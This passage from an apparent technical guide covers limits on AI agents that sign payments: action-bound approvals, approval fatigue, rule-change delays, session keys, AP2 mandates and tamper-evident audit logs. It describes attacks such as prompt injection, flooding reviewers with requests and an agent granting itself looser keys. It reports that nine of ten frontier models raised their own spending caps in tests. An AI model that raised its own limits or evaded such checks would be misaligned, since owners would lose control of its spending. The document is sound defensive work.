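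British banks can delay only suspicious payments. They normally have to credit the payee by the end of the next business day, as the UK government explains in its summary of *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Since 30 October 2024, the payer's bank may take up to 72 hours more, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) lists the conditions. By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must also need more time to ask the customer or a third party about the payment, and the delay must last no longer than necessary. The bank has to tell the payer about the delay and bears some liability to them, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations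 to take effect on 30 October* (2024).

The rule barely inconveniences honest customers because most payments aren't delayed. But the bank must suspect fraud before it can delay a payment, so a forged invoice for an ordinary amount would probably go straight through. The rule also applies only when someone else is dishonest, so it wouldn't cover an agent that typed an extra zero. A company can treat the bank's delay as a second chance to stop fraud, but not as a replacement for its own delay.

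### Tying an approval to one payment

Approval avoids the problem of unread notices, because silence counts as a refusal. It raises another one, which is whether the person approves what will actually happen. European payment law has dealt with this for years through a rule called dynamic linking. As *Approve What, Exactly?* summarises it, the code that confirms a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. One way to do this is to compute

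code = f(secret key, payee, amount, random number)

The bank recomputes the code from the payment it is about to make. If a fraudster has changed the payee, the codes differ and the bank refuses the payment. A code that proved only that the customer was present would also work for the fraudster's payment.

An approver can judge a bank transfer by its amount and payee, but some other actions an agent takes require more detail. An email, for instance, can be harmful because of its text or an extra recipient. In simulations in the same paper, an approver who saw only the payee and amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for one who saw every detail.

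The paper's own design, Agent Step-Up, extends the idea to any action:

1. The agent sends a proposed action to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway stores the action in a standard form and computes its hash.
3. It builds a description from the stored action and shows it on the owner's phone. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the owner approves, the phone signs a message that contains the hash.
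5. The gateway carries out the stored action once and ignores any later version from the agent.

The phone's security chip signs the message but doesn't display it, so the owner still depends on the gateway to show the right description. An owner who trusts the gateway to hold the rules already relies on it.

In tests with 15 current language models as approvers, the models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's account of what it wanted to do, and 98% when they saw the description built from the action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

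A simulated person who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen did worse. The true description beside it made no difference, and 54% of the attacks with a false explanation succeeded. Removing the explanation lowered this to 5%. The language models weren't misled in this way, but the researchers didn't test real people. Until someone does so, leaving the agent's explanation off the approval screen seems safer.

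### Bybit

In February 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. According to Spark's *Bitcoin Vaults*, an article on a payment network's website, the money was in an offline wallet that needed several people's signatures. The attackers compromised the interface the signers used, and the signers approved a malicious transaction.

Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless person. If each of three people independently missed a bad transaction 10% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But people who look at the same screen don't fail independently if it shows false transaction details, because each of them can check carefully and still approve a theft. At least one signer needs to decode the transaction with different software on a different machine.

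Spark argues that a delayed withdrawal would have given Bybit time to detect and reverse the theft. That is possible, though the article is arguing for vaults. A delay would have helped only if somebody had checked the pending transaction outside the compromised interface, or had noticed that nobody had intended such a withdrawal.

### How agent software handles approval

Most developers use the approval step in their agent runtime, the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools, rather than building their own. *Approve What, Exactly?* audited ten runtimes, nine by running them with a stand-in for the language model and the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. Some runtimes have more than one approval mechanism and one has none, so the counts below are of mechanisms the researchers could measure.

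| Question | Measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the action that runs be the one the person approved? | 8 | Yes in 3, partly in 1, no in 4 |
| Does one approval allow only one action? | 7 | Yes in 2; in the other 5, the same approval could sometimes work twice |
| Does anything limit the number of waiting requests? | 7 | No in all 7 |

The OpenAI Agents SDK was among the runtimes that tied the approval to the action. By the researchers' reading of the documentation and code, none of the runtimes produced a record an outsider could use to verify who had approved what. Most stored an approval as only a yes or no.

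The audit covers default behaviour in particular versions, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. It leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which the researchers didn't run. They also tested two designs outside the audit, the Agent Payments Protocol and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and found that both tie approvals to the action well. Solutions therefore exist, but an owner can't assume that a system with an "approve" step uses one.

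The safest arrangement for signing is to keep approval out of the runtime. If the policy verifier prompts the person for approval and then signs the bytes it has stored, a weakness in the runtime can't change what the person approved.

### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who answers many requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, stops reading them. This is called approval fatigue, and an attacker can cause it by sending request after request. If a tired reviewer approves a bad request 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Locking the agent out after three refusals reduces that chance to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

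Agent Step-Up has such a lockout. It also allows each agent session only one waiting request and merges repeated requests. Even with these limits, flooding a simulated reviewer with requests succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, down from 100% without the limits. Jian Sheng Wang acknowledges the same weakness in AESP, the agent payment protocol whose eight checks send every exception to the owner. He gives the example of 50 review requests in 30 minutes and says AESP doesn't yet limit the number of requests or detect fatigue.

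Asking for approval less often helps if the owner drops the right requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a reviewer who became more careless with each request in a session of ten tasks.

| When the agent has to ask | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 62% |
| For every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

The last policy did slightly better than asking every time, but most of its failures were attacks where the agent no longer had to ask for approval. The policies' ranking also changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the small difference between the lower two rows proves little. Anthropic's trial with paid testers suggests that real people may do worse than these simulations.

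Many systems reduce the number of approval requests by offering a button that permits similar actions in future. In the simulations, this button raised the success rate of one kind of attack on a careless reviewer from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later actions. The button is safer if the permission fixes the payee, limits the amount and the number of uses, and expires soon.

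The purchasing company can best reduce approval fatigue by letting invoices that match a recorded order through without human approval. Reviewers are then more likely to check the few remaining requests properly.

### Who may change a limit

All these controls depend on rules that someone can edit, and the agent may try to edit them. In *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), nine of ten frontier models raised their own spending cap in at least one run when they could reach the approval channel. Loosening a rule must therefore require a person, using a device and an account that the agent can't operate.

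Loosening a rule also needs a delay. Suppose payments to new accounts wait 24 hours, but an administrator can immediately add an account to the list of known suppliers, which are paid automatically. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login can add an account and start collecting payments within minutes. Because the attacker only has to wait out the shorter delay, a change that removes a delay should take at least as long as the delay it removes. Shortening the delay itself from 24 hours to one should also take 24 hours.

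Wango and colleagues report that UPCX, a cryptocurrency payment project, delayed users' withdrawals by one to three days and governance proposals by seven days, but imposed no delay on its administrators. On 1 April 2025, an attacker took over one administrator's wallet, replaced the contract's code with a version that skipped the wait, and moved 18.4 million tokens in a single transaction. Wango and colleagues put the loss at $70 million. UPCX afterwards required five of nine people to approve an administrator's action.

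Tightening a rule can take effect immediately. If someone wrongly lowers a cap or removes a supplier, the company may pay an invoice late, whereas a day's delay in stopping a compromised agent could be expensive. More people, and even an automatic monitor, can therefore have the power to tighten rules. Beanstalk's members later considered such an arrangement with the monitoring company Hypernative. The proposal, listed on Goverland, would have let Hypernative's system remove functions from the contract in an emergency, while only a group of trusted people could add or change them.

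It isn't always obvious whether a change loosens the rules. Correcting a supplier's account number, for example, adds a new payee, even though it looks like routine maintenance. For rules written in Cedar, the solver can compare the old and new versions, and the change waits if the new version permits anything the old one didn't. Lifting a pause also loosens the rules, so a false alarm can delay the company by a day. The company can reduce this delay by letting two people together restore exactly the rules that applied before the pause.

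AESP sorts changes by the approval they need:

| Change | Approval |
| --- | --- |
| Raise a budget, widen what the agent may do, or clear the address list | Owner's fingerprint or face scan |
| Add an address, remove a time restriction, lower the minimum balance, stop reviewing first payments, or extend an expiry date | Owner's ordinary confirmation |

The software applies a change only if the owner has signed it on their own device. The owner can also freeze an agent at any time, though this doesn't recall payments already sent. AESP's division seems too lenient about new addresses, because adding an attacker's address can do more harm than raising a budget by 10%, yet needs the weaker approval. The table also sets no waiting period for any change.

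### Validation Gate

An owner who rents a signing service has to worry about the provider as well, because the provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems, might be able to change the rules. Dfns, a wallet company, offers a product for this case. de Lacheze-Murel and Genty, in *Introducing Validation Gate*, explain that Dfns normally checks customers' policies on its own servers. Validation Gate adds a check on the customer's server, just before the signature:

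1. The signer, which runs in the customer's own environment, receives a request to sign something or to export a key.
2. It sends the full transaction to a program that the customer has written. It adds a hash of the transaction and identifies the key that would sign.
3. The customer's program applies whatever rules the customer has chosen.
4. The signer continues only if the program returns the standard web response "200 OK". Any other answer, or none, cancels the request.

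Dfns provides no remote command to switch the check off, since an intruder in its systems could use one. The setting is in the customer's signer configuration. The connection between the signer and the customer's program is authenticated, so an impostor can't send the program false requests.

This is Dfns's description of its own product, and it applies only to customers who run the signer themselves. The check gives control over the final rules to whoever can edit the customer's configuration, rather than to Dfns. An agent that manages the customer's servers may be able to make those edits. The check also adds a point of failure, because nothing gets signed while the customer's program is down.

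The signer waits for the answer, so a person who takes an hour to decide probably can't give it during the call. The customer's program could refuse the request, ask the person, and store the hash of the transaction they approve. When the agent submits the same transaction again, the program compares the hashes and returns "200 OK" if they match.

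## Limits enforced by the party that accepts the signature

A thief who copies the purchasing company's bank key, or an agent that finds another way to use it, can skip the policy verifier. The signature then passes the bank's check, even on a $480,000 payment to a stranger.

The bank could still refuse the payment. Suppose the company has told it in advance that this key may pay only the 40 known suppliers, and at most $2,000 at a time. The bank then accepts a payment only if

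Verify(public key, payment, signature) = valid, **and** the payment is within that key's limits.

The thief can now profit only by controlling one of the 40 suppliers' accounts.

The limits must come from the owner, because a manipulated agent could make them up. The relying party can store them in advance, as the bank does here, or the agent can present them with each request in a mandate, a document that the owner has signed.

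### Smart-contract accounts and session keys

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and anyone who has that key can spend everything in the account. A smart-contract account is a program on the blockchain that holds the money and applies its own rules about which signatures to accept. Its owner can keep the main key offline and give the agent a session key, a separate key that has narrow permissions and expires after a short time.

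Ethereum's ERC-4337 standard defines how instructions reach such an account and the order in which the checks run. The account's own code determines what a signature means, so each wallet developer has to write the rules for session keys.

Suppose the company puts 20,000 USDC into a smart-contract account and grants the agent a session key with these limits:

- **Scope:** the "transfer" function of the USDC contract, to three suppliers' addresses
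- **Cap:** 5,000 USDC in total
- **Expiry:** seven days

A payment of 900 USDC then works like this:

1. **Grant.** The owner uses the main key to have the account store the session key's public key and its limits. This happens once.
2. **Request.** The agent writes a UserOperation, ERC-4337's name for an instruction to an account. It contains the account's address, a serial number, the call that transfers 900 USDC, and the highest network fee the account will pay. The agent signs a hash of all this with the session key. The hash also covers the network's chain ID, so nobody can reuse the signature on another network.
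3. **Delivery.** A bundler, which is a program that collects UserOperations and submits them for a fee, tries out the validation and then sends the operation to a shared contract called the EntryPoint. A bundler can drop an operation, but any change to it invalidates the signature.
4. **Validation.** The EntryPoint asks the account whether it accepts the operation. The account runs the checks below and returns the expiry time, after which the operation is invalid.
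5. **Execution.** If validation succeeds, the EntryPoint calls the account again with the same data, and the account transfers the 900 USDC.

```
validate(operation):
    refuse unless the EntryPoint is calling
    k    = session key that signed operation     or refuse
    call = decode(operation.callData)            or refuse
    refuse unless call is within k.scope
    refuse if k.spent + call.amount > k.cap
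    refuse if operation.maxFee > k.maxFee
    k.spent = k.spent + call.amount
    return k.expiry
```

Someone who steals the session key after this payment can send at most 4,100 USDC, only to the three suppliers, and only until the week ends.

The code adds the amount to the total during validation because the EntryPoint validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any of them. If it did so during execution, several payments in one bundle could each be checked against the same total and pass, as can happen with simultaneous requests to a policy verifier. Under the standard, bundlers normally include only one operation per account, but an attacker can run a bundler that ignores this.

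The fee limit is there because the account usually pays network fees in ether, which a cap on USDC doesn't cover. A thief who also runs a bundler could sign an operation with a very high fee and collect it. The audit of the Lightning signer found similar gaps.

A developer can also make the mistake of including the account's own functions in the scope, which may let the agent grant itself a session key with looser limits. ERC-4337 treats an expiry time of zero as no expiry, so if an account treats a missing date as zero, the key never expires. An ordinary account that runs contract code through EIP-7702 still has its original key, which can sign ordinary transactions that bypass the session limits.

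### ERC-8196

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines a common set of limits for wallets that agents use. The proposal dates from 14 March 2026 and had the status "Final" by late November, so its text is settled, but wallet developers do not have to implement it.

The owner registers a policy that contains the agent's address, the permitted actions, lists of permitted and blocked contracts, a maximum value per transaction, an optional daily maximum, and start and end times. The agent signs each action together with the policy's hash, and the wallet contract refuses actions that break the policy. The owner can revoke the policy early.

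The required fields would limit the purchasing agent only loosely. They cap value in wei, the smallest unit of ether, so the cap doesn't limit USDC transfers, which have a value of 0 however many tokens they move. The policy has no field for recipients, which a function-level allow-list would include. It also lists permitted actions as plain words, such as "swap", with no rule for matching them to the data in a call. A wallet with only these checks could let the agent send all its USDC to a stranger, so a developer would have to add stricter ones.

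ERC-8196 also requires the wallet to look up the agent's risk score under a companion standard, ERC-8126, and to refuse if the score is too high. This can stop an agent with a known bad history, but it does little against prompt injection, because an agent that an attacker manipulated a minute ago still has its old score. The threshold field is called "minVerificationScore" but sets a maximum, because lower scores mean lower risk. A developer who treated it as a minimum would accept the riskiest agents and refuse the safest.

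### Payment mandates in AP2

No contract holds the money in a card payment, so the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sends the owner's limits with the purchase. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model involved as a potential attacker.

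Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the owner's card details.

If the owner is present, the agent fills a shopping cart and the merchant signs its contents and price. The owner reviews them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves both mandates there. The agent only passes the mandates on, and the other parties would detect any change to them.

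If the owner is absent, the owner approves conditions instead of an exact cart. A sample in the documentation concerns a pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9:

1. **The owner approves the conditions.** The trusted surface shows the product, one permitted merchant and a maximum price of $200. After the owner confirms, it creates two signed "open" mandates, which are valid for an hour. Both contain the agent's public key, so nobody can use them without the agent's private key. The payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate.
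2. **The merchant signs a cart.** It contains the sneakers at $199.
3. **The agent adds two "closed" mandates.** It signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's cart and a hash that ties it to its open mandate. In the sample, the agent signs the payment 13 seconds after the open mandates were created.
4. **The credential provider verifies the payment mandates.** It checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, which is 19,900 cents against a limit of 20,000. Then it releases a payment token for this purchase.
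5. **The merchant verifies the checkout mandates.** It checks that they refer to its latest cart and that the cart meets the owner's conditions.
6. **The payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this cart.** The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the price rises to $219, the agent can still sign, but the credential provider must refuse. A party that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or the credential provider can also return an error that brings the owner back to approve the exact purchase.

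One weak point in these checks is the key that signs the open mandates. It may belong to the company that provides the agent, as it does in the sample, with the company signing after the owner has approved the mandates on the company's screen. The company must keep that key away from the agent, because anyone who can use it can write new mandates with any limits.

A manipulated agent could also try to reuse a mandate, for example by making five separate $199 purchases with one $200 mandate. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a signed rejection before it uses a mandate again, but makes it optional ("MAY") for payment providers to reject overlapping mandates. If the provider doesn't reject them, this limit depends on software on the agent's side. Adding a budget to the mandate should help, because whoever checks a budget has to keep a running total.

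The third is the merchant's interest in making the sale. The credential provider checks the price and the payee, but only the merchant compares the goods with the owner's list. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. A dishonest merchant on the owner's list could accept a cart with the wrong shoes for $199. The owner could then use the mandate as evidence, but the payment would already have gone through.

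### A software release that needs two signatures

A relying party can also limit a key by requiring a signature from a second key. For the earlier program with 100,000 users, the publisher can build two public keys into the updater, one for the agent that signs releases and one for a human reviewer.

1. The agent builds the release and signs its hash and version number.
2. The reviewer checks the source code, builds it on a separate machine and compares the hashes. If they match, the reviewer signs the same hash and version number. For this to work, the same source code must always produce exactly the same file.
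3. The updater installs the release only if both signatures are valid and the version is newer than the installed one.

If the updater requires signatures from both the agent and a reviewer, someone who steals the agent's key can't publish anything alone. The updater checks both signatures itself, whereas with threshold signing it would receive one ordinary signature. It also has to require both signatures on any message that replaces a key, or the agent could replace the reviewer's key with a second key of its own.

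The protection covers only machines whose updater enforces it. If 8% of users still have an older updater that accepts the agent's signature alone, a thief with the agent's key can get a malicious update accepted on 8,000 machines. Urgent security fixes also have to wait for the reviewer, so the publisher may want several reviewers, any one of whom can sign.

A code repository can apply a similar rule by refusing changes to its main branch until a second person has signed or approved them. This covers everyone who gets the code from that repository. But an administrator can usually switch the rule off, so the agent must not have an administrator's login or control of a second account.

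### Comparing the two places to check

| | Check before the key signs | Check by the relying party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If someone steals the agent's key | The thief avoids every limit | The limits still apply |
| Who can see the rules | The owner and whoever runs the verifier | On a public blockchain, everyone; with AP2, each party sees the conditions it has to check |
| Cost | The owner runs a verifier | Each on-chain check adds to the network fee; merchants and payment providers need new software |
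| Changing a rule | The owner edits the rules in one place | The owner sends a transaction to each account or signs a new mandate |
| Covering several networks | One verifier can cover a bank, several blockchains and a code repository | Each relying party applies its own limits and keeps its own total |

To protect privacy, AP2 replaces some details in a mandate with hashes, and the agent reveals to each party only the details that party needs. If the owner allows five merchants, each can verify that it is on the list without learning the names of the other four.

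The last row affects the largest possible loss, because separate caps add up. With a cap of 5,000 USDC on each of four networks, the agent can spend 20,000 USDC, whereas a policy verifier that handles all four can keep one total across them.

### Bugs, coarse rules and uneven adoption

A bug in a smart-contract account directly exposes the money it holds, and attackers can study the code on the blockchain. ERC-4337 reduces the code each account needs by moving shared work into the EntryPoint contract. A flaw there that let someone skip validation could affect every account that relies on the contract, so the standard calls for the EntryPoint to be audited and formally verified.

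In January 2024, the security company OpenZeppelin reviewed changes to the shared code. Its *ERC-4337 Account Abstraction Incremental Audit* lists 24 issues, none of critical or high severity, and the developers resolved them all. This is reassuring about those changes, but the audit doesn't cover the session-key code that each wallet developer adds.

A relying party also knows less about the owner's business than the owner does. A smart contract can check the recipient and the amount, but it can't read the company's order system. It would pay a forged invoice from a listed supplier unless the company also recorded its orders on the blockchain. AP2 can limit a purchase to particular products, but the parties have to interpret the conditions the same way. Its documentation defines price limits in whole cents, but one example uses 100.50. A provider that read a limit of 20,000 cents as dollars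 would allow 100 times the intended amount.

Few owners can yet rely on every merchant to check a mandate. Google said at the launch of AP2 that more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. But Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. Under UCP, AP2 applies only if both the merchant and the shopping platform declare support for it.

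If a merchant doesn't support mandates, AP2 allows the purchase to fall back to an ordinary checkout without an agent. But an agent that knows the owner's card number could fill in that checkout itself, and nobody would verify a mandate. The owner should therefore keep the card number away from the agent.

### Using both

The purchasing company can use its policy verifier for detailed rules and the relying party for a broader limit. The verifier compares each payment with the recorded orders and adds up spending across all accounts. If a thief steals the session key, the smart-contract account still enforces its 5,000 USDC cap. If the account's code fails to enforce the cap, the verifier still limits the agent. However, the verifier can't stop withdrawals made through a flaw that lets anyone take money without a valid signature.

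The account's cap should be higher than the verifier's limit. If the agent normally spends 3,000 USDC a week and the verifier's limit is close to that, a cap of 5,000 in the account lets the company raise the verifier's limit for a busy week without a blockchain transaction. If both limits were 3,000, every increase would require two changes, and payments beyond the old limit would fail until the company had made both.

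AP2 can use the same combination. It suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. If the language model can't change or bypass that code, the code can also prevent the model from using a mandate twice when the payment provider doesn't check for reuse.

### Who answers for a permitted but bad purchase

Mandates can show that a purchase met the conditions the owner set, but the purchase can still be a bad one. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that no longer includes checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

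The loss could fall on the owner who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent negotiated worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, or the payment provider. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also founded an AI company, argues that existing dispute procedures may offer a remedy but don't clearly settle who should pay. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the owner to approve every purchase. Deciding who should pay is harder when the owner approves only the conditions for a purchase.

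She proposes settling responsibility in advance, for instance by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they made businesses without chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This could work well when a model plainly ignores an instruction. It would be harder to apply to the hotel example if the owner never said how close to the beach the hotel had to be. Wagman also doubts that private standards will settle the matter, because each company writing them would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

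AP2 aims to provide evidence for such disputes. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the mandates and receipts can together show what the owner approved and what each party received. The specification does not cover how disputes are resolved, so card networks and courts still have to decide who pays.

More precise conditions, such as an owner's ban on nonrefundable bookings, would prevent some of these disputes. Version 0.2 has standard conditions for merchants, products, amounts and dates, but none for refund terms, even though the cart in the sneaker example includes a 30-day return policy. Developers can define new conditions, but a merchant or payment provider that doesn't recognise one must refuse the purchase.

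## Audit logs and key revocation

AP2's mandates and receipts can help settle a dispute about one purchase. To notice that an agent has been signing things it shouldn't, the owner needs a record of everything the agent has asked for. The owner also needs a way to stop the agent quickly.

### What a log entry should contain

The policy verifier writes an entry for every signing request, including those it refuses. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent had already made $9,100 of automatic payments when it asked to pay another $1,250. The entry for that request could look like this:

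| Field | Content | Why the owner needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 3 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
| Time | 3 November, 18:42:07 | To compare the log with bank statements and other records |
| Caller and key | Purchasing agent, session 5120; bank key | To know which access to cancel |
| Request | The exact payment message, or its hash | To prove what the agent asked to have signed |
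| Rule version | 12 | To know which limits applied |
| Counters | $9,100 signed in the past 24 hours | To check the decision |
| Decision and reason | Refuse: the total would reach $10,350 and the cap is $10,000 | To spot attacks and badly written rules |

An owner who logs only hashes must keep the messages somewhere else, so that an auditor can use the message, the rule version and the counters to rerun the decision months later. A different result points to a bug or tampering.

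A log entry can name a caller who didn't originate the request. An entry for the Bankrbot transfer would have named Grok's account, although a stranger had written the instruction. The verifier should also log which outside material the agent has read, where that information is available.

An HSM's own log is a useful second record. According to Yubico's *Get Log Entries*, the YubiHSM 2, a small USB HSM, records the type of each command, the login and key used, the result and a clock reading, but not the signed data or its hash. The owner can therefore count the signatures but can't tell what the key signed. If the verifier's log shows 38 signed payments and the device's log shows 39 signing commands, somebody has either used the key without the verifier or deleted an entry from the verifier's log.

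### Hash chains

The investigators at DigiNotar couldn't rely on logs stored on servers the intruder controlled. A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect, because the hash of each entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from a random number, here 415.

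| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: signed, $1,340 | 7 × 415 + 1,340 = 4,245 | 245 |
| 2: signed, $1,560 | 7 × 245 + 1,560 = 3,275 | 275 |
| 3: refused, $1,250 | 7 × 275 + 1,250 = 3,175 | 175 |

Suppose an intruder changes the second amount to $1,160. The hash of that entry should now be 875, so the recorded 275 is wrong. If the intruder corrects it, the third hash no longer fits, because it should now be 375. Hiding one change therefore means recomputing every later hash. (The toy version is easy to fool, since $560 gives the same hash as $1,560. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, which the YubiHSM 2 uses for its own chain.)

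But an intruder who controls the log can instantly recompute the later hashes. Once the third hash is 375, the chain is consistent again. Signing the hashes doesn't help if the intruder can also use the signing key. The rewrite can be detected only if someone elsewhere has kept the old value, 175.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that takes little computation and prevents an intruder from reading log entries written before a break-in, or from changing or destroying them without detection. Commonly, the machine protects each entry with a secret, hashes that secret to produce the next one, and then erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current secret and can't reverse the hash to recover earlier ones. A trusted machine that kept the first secret can recompute the others and check every entry. The method doesn't protect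 entries written after the break-in, which the intruder can forge.

### Merkle trees

An outsider who keeps the latest hash of a hash chain can detect a rewrite of the log, but must read every entry added since then to check that a newer hash continues from it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach write that proving a log of 80 million events contains a randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. Their prototype, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

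A tree of this kind, a Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root. With seven entries it looks like this, where h4 is the hash of entry 4 and D is the hash of h3 and h4 together:

```
                 root
              /        \
           A              B
         /   \          /   \
       C       D      E      h7
      / \     / \    / \
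    h1   h2 h3   h4 h5  h6
```

Auditors need two kinds of proof from the log.

- **An entry is in the log.** For entry 4, the log sends the entry together with h3, C and B. The auditor computes h4 from the entry, then D from h3 and h4, then A from C and D, and finally the root from A and B. If the result equals the published root, the entry is there and nobody has changed it.
- **A newer log continues an older one.** When the log had four entries, its root was A. An auditor who noted A at the time asks for B and hashes the two together. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are still the same.

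A proof of continuity for *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 28 for 80 million entries.

Somebody has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows nobody will audit certain entries can change them without being caught. The tree also doesn't stop an intruder from deleting the whole log, so the owner needs a copy on another machine.

### Outside witnesses

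The best-known use of Merkle trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how a company that issues certificates submits each one to a log and receives a signed timestamp. Browsers can reject certificates that lack this timestamp. The logs don't prevent false certificates, but website owners can watch them for certificates they never ordered. With such a log, Google could have noticed DigiNotar's false certificate for itself.

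Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log, each of which can pass every check. An intruder in the purchasing company could show the company's auditor a version without the forged invoices and the bank a version that includes them.

Witnesses close this gap. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* defines a witness as a server that remembers, for each log, the latest number of entries and the root. It adds its signature to a new root in four steps:

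1. The log sends the new number of entries, the new root and a proof that the new log continues the one the witness last saw.
2. The witness checks the log's signature, its own record and the proof.
3. It saves the new number and root.
4. It returns a signature with the time.

The witness must check its record and save the new values in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could return the record to an older state, much as simultaneous payments can together exceed a cap.

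If auditors accept a root only when three of five witnesses have signed it, two conflicting versions of the log would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness never does this. If auditors require four of five, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but auditors cannot accept a new root whenever two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses confirm that log entries haven't changed, but they don't check the contents. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, explains that a witness for a log of device software can't tell whether the software is legitimate. A compromised verifier can also log "$1,340 to a known supplier" while it signs something else, and the witnesses won't detect the false entry. The owner has to compare the log with other records, such as the bank statement and the HSM's count of signatures.

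Public witnessing is also new. The article reports 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians around the world, all backed by one team, and in April 2026 transparency.dev was still preparing its production witness. A company doesn't have to wait for public witnesses, because its accountant or insurer can run one. The witness receives only numbers and hashes, which reveal nothing about the payments. If the verifier has its log witnessed every ten minutes, an intruder can still rewrite up to the last ten minutes of entries.

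### Logging before signing

The verifier should save the log entry before it releases the signature, as it should with the daily total. Otherwise an attacker who can crash the machine at the right moment could obtain signed payments that don't appear in the log.

Saving the entry on the verifier's own disk isn't enough if an intruder controls that machine. A stricter design has the verifier send the entry to a log server elsewhere, and the hardware holding the key signs only after it receives a signed receipt from that server. The verifier then adds a second entry recording whether the signature succeeded. With this design, nothing can be signed while the log server is down. Certificate Transparency's timestamps work like these receipts, except that the browser checks them.

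The YubiHSM 2 can enforce a similar rule itself. Yubico's *Logging and Logs* says that the device has room for 62 log entries and normally overwrites the oldest when it runs out. In Force Audit mode, the device instead refuses any command it can't log until someone has collected the entries. It still lets programs log in, since otherwise nobody could read the log. According to the documentation of *yubihsm 0.20.0*, a software library for the device, the collecting program then sends the device the number of the last entry it has read. An owner can also set the mode so that only a factory reset turns it off.

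In Yubico's test of this mode, a program tries to sign and verify 32 times in a row and the device stops it with the error "log full". If each payment adds three log entries, two for logging in and one for the signature, an empty log has room for 20 payments and the 21st fails. The owner therefore needs a program that collects entries throughout the day, and an alarm that goes off if that program stops. An attacker who can log in to the device can also block legitimate payments by filling the log with harmless commands.

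Larger HSMs can stop for the same reason. Thales' *Audit Logging General Advice and Recommendations* warns that ordinary cryptographic commands fail once the log storage is full, and Entrust's *nShield Audit Log Service* says nShield devices will then refuse certain commands. For payments, stopping is usually the right choice, because paying an invoice late costs less than an unrecorded theft. But the key that signs revocation messages should be in a different device, or a full log could prevent the owner from revoking anything.

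Yubico's documentation contradicts itself on whether the device logs commands by default. *Logging and Logs* says it logs all commands, while *Set Command Audit Option* says logging is off. Force Audit mode may not stop signing if the device isn't logging the signing command, so an owner should read both settings from the device itself.

### Signed proof of a decision

A log entry says that the verifier applied rule version 12, but a customer who rents the verifier may want evidence that it did. In early 2025, Turnkey's customers had to take its word for what ran in its enclaves. Turnkey's *Introducing Verifiable Policy Decisions* announces optional proofs that its policy engine made a decision inside an enclave. The announcement is a vendor's description of its own product and doesn't explain what a proof contains. In general, a customer would have to check four things:

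1. The decision carries a valid signature and names the exact request and rules.
2. An attestation shows that the signing key belongs to an enclave with a particular measurement.
3. The published source code produces that measurement.
4. The rules are the ones that the customer wrote.

Such a proof has the same weaknesses as attestation, including attacks on the hardware. It also covers only a single decision. A provider could present a valid proof for that decision while hiding others, so customers also need a log that lets them detect missing entries.

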